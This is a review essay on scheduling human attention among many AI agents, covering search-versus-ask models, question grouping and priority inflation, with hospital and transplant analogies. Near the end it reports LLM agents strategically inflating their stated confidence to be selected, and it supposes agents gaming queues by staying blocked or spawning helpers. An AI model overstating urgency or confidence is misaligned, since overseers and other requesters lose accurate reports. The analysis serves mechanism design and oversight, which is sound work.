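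The index exists only if raising the penalty for helping can switch the best choice from helping to not helping but never back. Dahiya and colleagues derived conditions for this that an engineer can check one robot at a time. In their simulations, the index rule came close to the optimum on small problems and remained practical for large fleets. In *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams*, Cai, Dahiya and colleagues instead plan one operator's whole schedule, but their method can find the best schedule only for small and medium-sized problems.

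Ranking robots by index can still put the wrong one first. If being stuck costs B \$3 a minute instead of \$1, its index rises to \$3, which is still below A's \$4, so the operator helps A first. But if each minute of help has a 50% chance of freeing a robot, helping A first costs \$10.40 on average until both robots are moving, while helping B first costs \$9.45. The index is calculated as if help cost the same in every future minute, although the operator will have time for the second robot as soon as the first is free.

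### Search, work or ask

AI agents differ from these robots in that they can often find the missing information themselves. Wang and colleagues modeled the choice between searching for it and asking a person. Each task lacks one piece of information and may also include work that doesn't depend on it. In each period, an agent can either search its records or do one unit of the other work. It can also send a question to the person, who is available in each period with probability a and can then answer one question. While the question waits, the agent can keep working or searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer.

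A central program makes all the decisions and tries to minimize the total penalty. Each unfinished task adds its weight w to the total every period, so a higher weight means a more urgent task. Every search, question and answer also adds a penalty.

Let p be the chance that the records contain the information, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

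q(k) = p × α × (1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p × (1 − α)^k)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search succeeds 30% of the time. The chance that the next search succeeds falls to 21% after one failure and 4% after four.

Suppose the penalty is 0.1 for a search, 1 for an answer and 1 for each period of delay. If the person is available half the time, a successful search avoids the need for an answer and an average wait of two periods, a total penalty of 3. While its question waits, an agent with nothing else to do should therefore keep searching as long as the chance of success is above 0.1/3, or 3.3%. It should give up after five failures.

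How long an agent should search before asking for help depends on the penalty for notifying the person. If the penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately and search while it waits. If the penalty is 8, the agent should ask only after three failed searches.

### Why an agent with other work may ask sooner

It seems natural for an agent with plenty to do to put off its question, but sometimes it should ask sooner. Suppose one search is enough to show whether the records contain the answer, and there is a 50% chance that they do. The person is available half the time. A notification, an answer and a period of delay cost 1 each, and a search costs 0.1. The expected total costs are:

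| Agent's other work | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

One period of other work adds 0.5 to the cost of searching first, because the agent still has to do that work if the search succeeds. It adds only 0.25 to the cost of asking first, because in three cases out of four the agent can do the work while it waits for the person or the person answers.

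The best choice therefore switches from searching to asking, and the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. The saving of 0.05 is tiny, but the example shows that an agent that asks more often isn't necessarily using people's time badly.

Asking first is worthwhile here because the agent can keep searching and withdraw the question, although the person ends up giving more answers. If sending a question ended the agent's search, the total cost of asking first would be 4.00, and the agent should search first. In a wider set of single-agent cases, Wang and colleagues found that withdrawal always reduced the total cost, while the expected number of human answers rose in 19% to 40% of cases. This benefit is lost if the interface halts an agent until someone answers.

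### A third task can reverse the order

A question's place in the queue can depend on unrelated tasks. Suppose the person is always available, no agent has other work, and one search settles whether the records contain the answer. Task A costs 4 per period, and a search has a 75% chance of succeeding. Task B costs 1 per period, and a search has a 10% chance. Task C costs 0.5 per period, and only the person knows the answer. A search costs 0.01, and a question and its answer together cost 0.10.

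| Unfinished tasks | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only A and B, the person answers one agent's question while the other agent searches. If the person answers A first, B has a 90% chance of needing another period, for an average penalty of 0.9. If the person answers B first, A has a 25% chance of needing another period, for an average penalty of 1.0. With the penalty for the extra questions included, answering A first is better by 0.035.

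Task C can get an answer in the second period only if the agent not answered first succeeds in its search. The chance of that is 10% if A is answered first and 75% if B is. Answering B first therefore shortens C's average wait by 0.65 periods, which saves 0.325 and outweighs A's small lead.

A and B are the same in both cases, so a score based only on each task's own state would rank them the same way both times. But A should rank above B in the first case and below it in the second, so no such score is always optimal. Smith's rule avoids this problem when every answer has to come from the person and no agent has other work, because then no search can free the person early.

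### The price of sharing a person

Finding the best plan for all tasks together is too much work for more than a few agents. If each task can be in 36 states, four tasks have 1.7 million joint states, and 48 tasks have more than 10^74. Wang and colleagues therefore solve the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair of tasks, then combine the results. For tasks i and j, they define the pairwise price of shared attention as

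price(i, j) = cost of i and j sharing one person − cost of i alone − cost of j alone

Suppose two agents can do nothing more until one person answers their questions. Their tasks have weights 4 and 1, and the person is available half the time, so each answer takes two periods on average. If each task had its own person, the total weighted wait would be 4 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 10. With one person, the task with weight 4 goes first and the other waits four periods on average, so the total is 4 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 12. Sharing the person adds 2, the lower weight multiplied by the extra two periods.

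The estimated cost of a larger group is the sum of its single-task costs and pairwise prices. If a third blocked task has weight 0.5, the single-task costs add up to 11 and the three prices to 4, for a total of 15. The true cost is also 15, because the tasks finish after two, four and six periods on average. The estimate is less accurate when three or more agents can still search.

In each period, the pairwise policy chooses a plan that specifies whose question to send, which one to answer if the person is available, and what each agent should do. It picks the plan with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated cost of the situation that would follow. In the three-task example, at most two tasks remain after the first answer, so the estimate is exact and the policy correctly has the person answer B first.

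Wang and colleagues proved that the policy's objective value is at most twice the minimum when no further search can succeed. With a faster search that doesn't try every plan, their program took 1.3 seconds to prepare the tables for 48 tasks and 44 milliseconds to make each decision.

### How much coordination saves

Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 864 artificial groups of three or four tasks, for which they could compute the optimum. They compared it with three simple rules and a congestion-blind policy, which plans for each task as if no other task needed the person.

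| Policy | Mean cost above optimum | Worst case | Pairwise policy's mean saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.87% | – |
| Congestion-blind policy | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, highest weight first | 30.9% | 236% | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 331% | 30.6% |

The savings of 18% to 31% over the simple rules come mostly from weighing the cost of searching against the cost of asking, which the congestion-blind policy does too. For a person with three or four agents, that policy would usually be good enough.

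Coordination matters more as the number of tasks grows. In simulations, the pairwise policy's average cost saving over the congestion-blind policy rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. Each average covers eight cases. The optimum is unknown for the larger groups of tasks, so how much further the cost could fall is also unknown.

The congestion-blind policy searches too little when the cost of searching is high. Suppose a search costs 1.5 and succeeds 24% of the time, and the person is available in a quarter of periods. For one blocked agent with weight 1, a successful search saves four periods of waiting and the 0.5 cost of an answer from the person. The search is worth 0.24 × (4 + 0.5) = 1.08, which is less than its cost. If three other blocked agents with the same weight need answers from the same person, success also saves each of them four periods of waiting. The search is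 then worth 0.24 × (4.5 + 3 × 4) = 3.96, so the agent should search.

Wang and colleagues used those success and availability rates in one of the settings of a small case study with language-model agents. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol worked on groups of four purchases, each of which required the cheapest supplier that could deliver on time. The agents had to find out the latest acceptable delivery time from old documents or from a scripted human. There were ten groups in each of four settings, and the mean costs were:

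| Person available | Search cost | Pairwise | Congestion-blind | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| 25% of periods | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| 25% of periods | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

The pairwise policy had the lowest mean cost in every setting, though it tied with two others when the person was always available and the search cost was high. Its largest saving over the congestion-blind policy was 11.2%, in the last setting, which is close to the 9.4% the model predicts. With ten groups, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way, so this result alone can't rule out that the policy made no difference.

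The agents chose the right supplier all 640 times and recognized every successful search. Wang and colleagues could therefore attribute the cost differences to coordination, but their study didn't test what happens when agents misread what they find.

### What the model leaves out

The model's least realistic assumption is probably that the person's availability is independent from one period to the next. People tend to check in, answer several questions and leave again. With one-minute periods and 25% availability, the average time to the next chance of an answer in the model is four minutes. A person who looks at questions for the first 15 minutes of every hour is also available 25% of the time, but a question that arrives at a random moment waits about 17 minutes on average. If the person answers in sessions like this, agents should have their questions ready when a session begins, including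 some they would otherwise have spent longer researching.

The model also assumes that every answer and successful search is correct. In *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator*, Costen, Gautier and colleagues consider robots that bid for help from an operator whose skill is uncertain. Wrong answers would make asking less useful, and outdated records would do the same for searching, so allowing for both errors could favor either one. The model doesn't let an agent act on a guess and correct its work later.

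A real system would have to estimate how often searches succeed and how often the person is available. Wang and colleagues gave the policy wrong values for these rates in 144 of the four-task groups. Its average gap from the optimum rose from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, but the largest gap rose to 10.3%. When the policy underestimated the person's availability by 20 percentage points, it did slightly worse than the congestion-blind policy, presumably because it gave too much weight to the person's time.

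Central control may be harder to arrange than good estimates. The program has to track the state of every task and be able to make each agent search or wait, which is difficult if the agents belong to different companies or departments. A pool of responders would also need new calculations, because the pairwise prices assume that one person answers everything. With 30 responders, an extra question usually delays the others much less than it does with one.

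### When a late answer stops helping

An agent that keeps working while its question waits has to know which work the answer could affect. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured what happens when information arrives late. They removed a detail from each task's instructions and supplied it at a fixed point in the agent's work. The full study had more than 6,000 runs. On one set of short tasks, these were the chances that an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts:

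| When the missing detail arrives | Detail about the goal | Detail about which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Providing a detail about the goal lost about three-quarters of its benefit between 10% and 30% of the way through the task. In an hour-long task, that is between six and 18 minutes in. If a question about the goal has to wait in a queue, the agent should pause any work that depends on the goal, even though this makes it look less productive.

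Gulati and colleagues conclude that details about data keep their value until about halfway, but the gain over never getting them had already fallen from 13 percentage points to 3 by the 30% mark. The exact shape of the decline is uncertain because each kind of detail was tested on only 5 to 28 combinations of task and model.

In 300 other sessions, the agents could choose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may do better, but a system that only reorders the questions it receives can't make up for an agent that asks too late.

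### Grouping questions

Grouping questions interrupts the person's other work less often but makes agents wait longer. Suppose six agents each ask one question an hour, and the person needs two minutes to switch to the agents' work and one minute to answer each question. Answering each question as it arrives takes 18 minutes an hour. Answering in two sessions an hour takes ten minutes but adds about 15 minutes to each wait, or 90 minutes in total. Grouping is therefore better if a minute of the person's time is worth more than about 11 minutes of an agent's waiting. If four of the six agents have enough other work to fill the wait, that threshold falls to about four minutes.

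Putting several questions into one message saves interruptions too, but it can make the message harder to answer. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, use a measure that takes both into account:

attention cost = the sum of (1 + reading effort + avoidability) over all messages that ask the user something

Reading effort and avoidability each range from 0 to 1. A language model rates both, penalizing messages that bundle several requests or ask for something the agent could look up. Under this formula, where higher scores mean more effort, two messages with necessary questions score at least 2 in total. Combined into one message, they score at most 2, however hard the result is to read, so the measure favors bundling by design. Human judges agreed with the measure 75% of the time about which of two conversations took more effort, but only for conversations with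 equal numbers of questions, so this doesn't show whether people prefer one long message or two short ones.

The study's results on limiting questions are more informative. Without a limit, customer-service agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. Across eight language models, a limit of one to three questions reduced attention cost by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the task-completion score. When the agent also checked each proposed question against the user's earlier answers, attention cost fell by another 13% with little further loss in task completion.

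All of these tests used simulated users and one agent at a time. A fixed limit per agent also gives the same allowance to an agent with one trivial question and an agent with three important ones. When many agents share a person, it would make more sense to set one limit for the whole group and give priority to the questions where an answer helps most.

### Making waiting questions visible

Coordination achieves little if the person doesn't notice that an agent is waiting. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who ran several coding agents at once. Errors and requests for clarification needed the fastest response, but they were the signals developers missed most consistently. They then built a tool that plans which tasks can run side by side and shows every agent's state on one screen. When an agent needs an answer, its card turns yellow and blinks.

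Sixteen developers each worked on two small projects for up to 20 minutes, one with the tool and one without. With it, they completed 63% more tasks per minute and had about one more agent running at the busiest moment (3.25 versus 2.31). The experiment can't separate the effect of noticing questions sooner from that of better planning. The developers didn't have to review the code or merge the changes, which can take much of the time in real projects.

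In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler signal with 30 people who did arithmetic while one agent filled in a spreadsheet. A small window changed color as the agent made repeated errors, and turned red when the agent had stopped and needed help. People did better with this display and its spoken summaries than with text updates, and their arithmetic didn't get worse. But with many agents, several windows could turn red at once, and the color alone would not show which agent to help first.

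People may know which agent needs them but not how to help it. The developers in the study by Long and colleagues did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents with the tool. An overview of the agents' progress helped them find the right conversation, but they still needed to look at the code to decide what to say.

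## When requesters overstate their urgency

A program that ranks agents' questions needs information about the consequences of delaying each one, and often only the agent asking can provide it. Priority inflation is when a requester overstates its urgency to get an answer sooner. Honest mistakes and sensible caution can look the same as priority inflation to the person reading the queue.

An agent might mark a question about a sales report as urgent when nobody needs the report until tomorrow. If the agent knows that, it is inflating the urgency. If it expects a meeting in an hour because its calendar is outdated, it is miscalibrated, because it sincerely reports a mistaken belief. An agent that sees a 10% chance that the payment system is charging customers twice is right to call that urgent, even though nine in ten such alarms will be false.

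Penalties may discourage agents from deliberately inflating their urgency, but an agent that overstates it by mistake needs better information, and one that overstates it out of caution should continue to do so. Overtriage by nurses is probably mostly due to error and caution, since a nurse gains little by ranking a patient too high.

### Why a free claim loses its meaning

Suppose only the requester knows how urgent its request is, and claiming urgency carries no penalty. In the pool of 26 responders, 10% of requests are truly urgent. If all requesters are honest, the priority formula gives a mean wait of 10 seconds for urgent requests and 4.3 minutes for routine ones, so a routine requester can shorten its wait by about 250 seconds by claiming to be urgent.

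The incentive to overstate urgency grows as more requesters do it. If 90% of requests are marked urgent, the truly urgent ones wait 67 seconds and those marked routine wait 29 minutes, so a false claim saves 28 minutes. Once every request is marked urgent, they all wait 3.9 minutes, the same as in an unranked queue. A single requester who honestly marked a request routine would then wait an hour and 42 minutes.

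After this collapse, the nine in ten requests that are routine each wait 25 seconds less than they did under honest ranking, while each urgent request waits almost four minutes more. An agent that sends only routine requests therefore has no reason to want the labels back. But an agent that sends both kinds should prefer honest ranking, as long as a minute's delay hurts its urgent requests more than its routine ones.

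### When agents have a reason to exaggerate

Agents that all pursue the same goal have no reason to exaggerate their urgency. In the model by Wang and colleagues, one program weights each task by the harm that delaying it would cause and minimizes the total harm, so a false weight would only make the result worse for everyone.

Costen and colleagues studied robots that bid for an operator's help. Each robot estimates how much better it would do with help than without it, and bids that amount. A bonus favors help that would reveal how skilled the operator is. The operator helps the highest bidder, and the robots pay nothing. In a simulation with four robots finding their way through a city, the average reward was −132, compared with −200 under the index rule of Dahiya and colleagues, which assumes the operator's skill is known. The bids are informative because the robots cooperate. If each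 robot optimized only its own route, it should bid as high as the system allowed.

Agents are likely to exaggerate urgency when developers reward each agent for finishing its own task, or when departments judge agents by their own output. A manager can also tell an agent to mark everything urgent. The agents at Anthropic that raised trivial and grave problems with equal concern were probably miscalibrated rather than exaggerating on purpose, because nothing suggests they gained by it.

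### Doctors who order scans "STAT"

Hospitals label an order STAT when staff should carry it out immediately. Radiology Business' *RSNA 2017* describes a study of brain scans at Grady Memorial Hospital in Atlanta from 2012 to 2015. STAT orders rose by 82% and routine orders by 2%, until 60% of all MRI orders were STAT. STAT brain scans then took 23.4 hours on average, compared with 15.5 hours for routine ones. Putting STAT orders first can't by itself make them slower than routine orders, so either staff had stopped following the label or the STAT patients were harder to scan.

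Senior trainee doctors taught junior ones to order a scan as STAT if they wanted it quickly. In a survey of 97 clinicians, only 4% knew that a STAT scan was supposed to start within 30 minutes, and many expected it the same day. The label had come to mean "today" to the people using it, so much of this overstatement was not lying in the ordinary sense.

Only 16% of the clinicians said they would still order a scan STAT if they could be sure of a routine one within 24 hours. Shortening the routine wait may therefore be one of the best ways to discourage requesters from overstating urgency. In the running example, a false claim of urgency shortens the requester's wait by 250 seconds when there are 26 responders, but by only 14 seconds when there are 30.

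A high share of requests marked urgent doesn't prove that requesters are exaggerating. Cui, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Decreasing Inappropriate STAT Image Ordering*, found that doctors at the University of Chicago ordered 51% of certain CT scans as STAT (urgent). But in a preliminary review of 227 of those orders, only 6% seemed inappropriate. Many of the patients may have needed a scan quickly, although the reviewers relied on the reasons the ordering doctors gave and may have missed exaggerations.

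Several hospitals have cut STAT orders by changing how doctors place them:

- Harvey, Alkasab and colleagues (2015), in *Curbing Inappropriate Usage of STAT Imaging at a Large Academic Medical Center*, report that a new policy cut the STAT share of inpatient scans from 22.1% to 5.4% in its first year. The median time before a scan fell by an average of 104 minutes across the types of scan.
- In *Stat! Improving Image Order Priority and Order to Completion Time*, doctors had to confirm the priority they chose and could pick a new middle category, "ASAP". STAT orders fell by 58.5% within a month.
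- The hospital in *Defining imaging priority categories decreases number of STAT orders* asked doctors whether they feared imminent neurological damage, and the software set the priority from the answer. STAT orders for the scans in the project fell by an average of 10%, and orders in the new ASAP category rose by 12%.

These studies all compare a hospital with itself before the change, and some hospitals also improved other steps, such as replacing paper forms. They are good evidence that hospitals can reduce STAT orders, but weaker evidence that doing so made scans faster. The question about neurological damage seems the easiest idea to copy. An agent could report whether money is leaving an account, and the queue could rank the request based on that. The agent could still lie, but a responder can check that claim more easily than a claim of urgency.

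### Charging for the delay to others

Dolan (1978), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Priority Queuing Problems*, proved that users do best by revealing their true delay cost if the price of priority equals the cost of the delay it imposes on others. Mendelson and Whang (1990), in *Optimal Incentive-Compatible Priority Pricing for the M/M/1 Queue*, derived such prices for one server and several classes of user. Under these prices, when each user chooses how many requests to send and at what priority, their choices maximize total value.

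In the pool of 26, moving one request from routine to urgent saves it 250 seconds, so by the conservation law the other requests together wait 250 seconds longer. About 249 of those seconds fall on routine requests and one on urgent requests. If a minute's delay costs 10 cents for a routine request and \$10 for an urgent one, the move costs the other requesters 59 cents in total.

Claiming urgency would cost a routine requester 59 cents and save it only 42 cents' worth of delay, so it has no reason to do so. An urgent requester saves about \$42 and should pay. A cautious agent should pay if it sees more than about a 0.4% chance of a real emergency. Above that same threshold, ranking its request as urgent does more good than harm, as long as few others are in the same position.

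Van Mieghem (2000), in *Price and Service Discrimination in Queuing Systems*, shows that similar prices work with the generalized c-mu rule if each customer is too small to affect the queue and all requests have the same distribution of handling times. A department that sends a third of the requests delays many of its own, so the full price would overcharge it. If handling times differ, a long request delays others more than a short one, and a single price for each class won't reflect that, but charging by actual handling time can help.

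The price also has to come out of a budget that the agent or whoever runs it wants to keep. But an agent that has spent its budget can't report an emergency. A department may also refuse to pay when the harm falls on someone else. If customers bear the cost of a double charge, the department may lose almost nothing by waiting, so it won't pay for priority even when the request is the most serious in the queue.

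### Rationing urgent claims

Rationing claims of urgency can discourage exaggeration without charging money. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) starts with two people voting between two options. Each cares either strongly or weakly about the outcome, and if strong feelings could break a tie, both would always claim to have them. With two such votes, the organizer can ask each person which one matters more. Exaggerating about one vote would then mean giving up influence on the other.

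Jackson and Sonnenschein's general mechanism links many decisions and limits how often each person can make each claim, based on how often that claim should be true. If 10% of an agent's requests are expected to be urgent, it must label exactly 10% of them urgent. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that participants do best by being as truthful as the limits allow, and that the share of forced lies shrinks toward zero as the number of linked decisions grows. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected a bound in the original paper but confirmed the theorem.

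The shrinking can be slow for rare emergencies. An agent in the running example sends 20 requests in a 40-hour week and would get two urgent labels. It would need more than two in about a third of weeks. The table shows how many truly urgent requests would have to go without a label:

| Requests covered by the ration | Urgent labels | Urgent requests left without a label |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 26% |
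| 200 | 20 | 8% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 3% |

Ten agents that share their labels can get from the first row to the second in a week. These figures assume that an agent sees all its requests before choosing which to label. An agent that has to decide as requests come up will do worse.

The proof also requires that the decisions be independent and that the organizer know how often urgency occurs. A software fault can break both conditions by making dozens of requests urgent on the same morning. The ration then runs out when the labels matter most, so an organization that rations urgent labels should have a way to suspend the limit.

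Artificial currencies are more flexible. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) contrasts them with an earlier scheme that gives each person 20 tokens for 40 periods, which suits only people who have an urgent need exactly half the time. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) describes a karma economy in which users bid points from their balance and the highest bidders get the resource. The system then redistributes the payments, so the average balance stays the same. An agent that rarely asks for help builds up points for an emergency, and nobody has to know in advance how often emergencies will happen.

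An agent with several real emergencies in a row can still run out of points. The problem is worse in schemes with a fixed budget and no later income. *To Spend or to Gain* (2024) finds that most recent theoretical work on such currencies studies schemes of this kind. Few points-based currencies have been used in practice. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) identifies only one working example, a system for distributing donated food among American food banks.

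Rations and currencies both work only if requesters care about their future requests. A coding agent that exists for one task has nothing to save for, so it should spend all its points on its first question. The department or the user would have to hold the points and decide which agents may spend them.

Letting each requester rank its own questions avoids some overstatement. *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation* (2026) models an organizer who can't see the jobs in any agent's queue and decides only which agent may use the server next. That agent then picks the job. A department with ten waiting questions and one turn has every reason to choose the question that matters most to it, but somebody still has to divide the turns among departments.

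### Checking claims afterward

An organization can instead let everyone claim urgency freely, check some of the claims later and penalize the false ones. With the earlier delay costs, a false claim gains the requester 42 cents. If the organization checks 5% of urgent claims, the penalty has to exceed about \$8 to deter false ones. Once 90% of requests claim urgency, a false claim saves 28 minutes, or \$2.80, and the penalty has to exceed \$56. An organization can therefore use a much smaller penalty if it starts audits while most requesters are still honest.

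A very large penalty deters cautious requesters from making reasonable claims of urgency. Suppose an agent sees a 50% chance that its request is urgent. Claiming urgency saves \$21 on average, so the agent should make the claim unless the penalty for being wrong is above about \$840. A penalty of \$1,000 would therefore deter it. The auditor should also judge a claim by what the agent could have known when it made it, so that agents aren't penalized for reasonable claims that turn out to be wrong.

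Heart transplants in the United States show what can happen when claims of urgency are reviewed only after they take effect. Since October 2018, the country has ranked adults waiting for a donor heart in six levels. A transplant center can request an exception if it thinks a patient is sicker than the standard criteria suggest. The patient moves up immediately, and a regional board reviews the request later. The six levels were partly meant to reduce the need for exceptions, but the share of listings with an exception has grown to between 30% and 40%.

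Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests*, studied 8,269 patients for whom centers had requested a status exception by the end of 2023. The median request took three days to reach the board, and 25.2% of the patients got a heart before their request arrived. Boards approved 96.9% of requests. They denied at least one request for 608 patients, but for 115 of them the denial came too late, after the transplant.

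Those 115 patients had moved ahead of 7,381 other candidates, and 117 of those candidates died or became too ill for a transplant within six weeks. The study can't show how many of them the exceptions harmed, because there were only 115 hearts and many of the candidates were far down the list.

High approval rates don't prove that centers were gaming the system either. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* found that patients with exceptions in the top two levels died less often while waiting than patients who met the standard criteria, while those in the next two levels died more often. The paper concluded that exceptions put patients at roughly the right level.

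Ahn and colleagues recommend reviewing requests before patients move up. They cite the liver-transplant system, which reviews exception requests in advance and in 2019 gave that work to a single national board with regularly updated guidelines. Decisions then came sooner and the approval rate fell, with no effect on deaths among waiting patients. Checking first is reasonable when a request can safely wait, and few of the heart patients died or became too ill in the days before the board received their requests. But a request about a payment system that is charging customers twice should move up immediately and be checked afterward.

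### Evidence that the requester controls

Even when requests are ranked by objective facts, a requester may be able to change those facts. The 2018 heart transplant rules gave the second-highest priority level to certain patients with an intra-aortic balloon pump, a device that supports a failing heart. *Survival trends in heart transplant patients supported on ECMO and IABP* reports that the odds that a transplant patient had this pump were 5.4 times as high after the change. Use of ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs, rose from 1.4% of transplant patients to 5.8%.

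These centers did not have to overstate anything, because the patients really were on the devices. Doctors may also have had good medical reasons. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* mentions the pump's ease of use, but also a suggestion that the increase reflects doctors' choices. In *Impact of the new heart allocation policy on patients*, most patients with certain heart-muscle or congenital diseases joined the list at level 4 and were at level 2 by the time of their transplant, apparently because of balloon pumps rather than the exceptions created for their diseases.

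Agents could do something similar. If the queue favors blocked agents, an agent can put off its other work until it really is blocked. If the queue counts how many other agents are waiting for the same answer, an agent can start several helpers that depend on it. It is safer to use measurements that the requester can't easily influence, such as the number of customers affected or a deadline set by another company.

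### Letting someone else rank

An independent person or triage agent gains nothing by exaggerating, but may know only what the requester has written. Researchers have tested language models in this position on reports of software security flaws. Companies often pay outsiders to report such flaws, and usually pay more for more severe ones. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10 and groups the scores into levels from "none" to "critical".

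*Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on 240 reports of software flaws whose severity the reporter and the software's vendor had agreed on. The best combination of model and prompt rated 49.6% of the reports correctly, while always answering "medium" would have been correct for 39.2%. Most wrong ratings were too high. Every combination overrated at least 45% of the reports, and even after seeing a worked example, no model recognized more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws.

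When a report described harm as possible, the models often treated it as if it had happened. They also tended to assume the worst when information was missing. The models had nothing to gain from this, so it is miscalibration, but it probably passes on some of the reporters' exaggeration. If the models instead assumed that missing information was harmless, a badly written report of a serious flaw would be ranked near the bottom.

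Several of the eight models, including GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, were old by late 2026, but a more capable model made a similar mistake in a small case study. A reporter wrote that users could change their e-mail address without a password, and the model inferred that an attacker could take over accounts, which the reporter had not claimed. It scored the flaw's severity at 6.1. When Feng and colleagues put the report into a form that separated the reporter's claims from the observed effects, the score fell to 4.2. They tried the form on only four reports, and two published severity ratings differed for three of them, so the correct score was uncertain.

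Models may do better with short, neutral descriptions. *VLAI* (2025), a classifier trained for this task, matched the later official severity level about 85% of the time. Its mistakes were usually off by one level and often slightly high. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose models on more than 31,000 short descriptions. According to Feng and colleagues, GPT-5 got about 79% of the individual CVSS components right. Jafarikhah and colleagues recommend giving models more context, but the longer reports in *Narratives Mislead* show that context from an interested party can mislead them.

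### Agents that exaggerate when it pays

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether AI agents deliberately exaggerate. In its experiments, several agents propose answers, and a coordinator uses only those with the highest stated confidence. The researchers held each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence constant, then asked the same model to state its confidence again under different payoffs.

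When agents were rewarded for being selected, their stated confidence rose by 22 percentage points compared with a neutral repeat of the question. Of the agents that could reach the cutoff for selection by exaggerating, 95.8% did so. Adding a reward for accuracy reduced the rise to 7 points, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff. An agent just below the cutoff can still gain by exaggerating because the accuracy reward in these tests falls with the square of the exaggeration. A small overstatement therefore reduces that reward very little, while crossing the cutoff brings the whole benefit of selection.

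Their remedy cancels the benefit an agent gets from being selected, checks a random sample of answers, and charges each agent for the value of the answer it displaces. Suppose two agents compete for one place. Agent A thinks its answer has a 50% chance of being right, and agent B reports 60%. If A claims 70%, it takes the place and pays 0.60 for displacing B, but earns only 0.50 on average when its answer is checked. If A had reported 50%, it would have paid nothing. A separate reward for accuracy discourages exaggerations too small to change who gets the place.

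In another test, the agents had a tool that showed the expected payoff of every possible report. With only the accuracy reward, 75.3% crossed the cutoff. The full remedy cut this to 0.8%, and a simpler version without the charge for displacing others cut it to 2.1%. The guarantee fails if the agent has a reason to want the place that the organizer hasn't counted. This could easily happen with help requests, because the benefit of a quick answer is hard to measure.

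The agents in these experiments overstated their confidence after the researchers told them the value of being selected. No published test seems to examine whether agents overstate urgency to reach a human sooner, or whether they learn to do so without instructions when training rewards them for finishing quickly. An organization could test its own agents similarly by having each one rate some requests twice, once when the rating affects the queue and once when it doesn't. An agent that gives the same high rating both times is probably miscalibrated or cautious, while one that raises the rating only when it affects the queue is overstating urgency.
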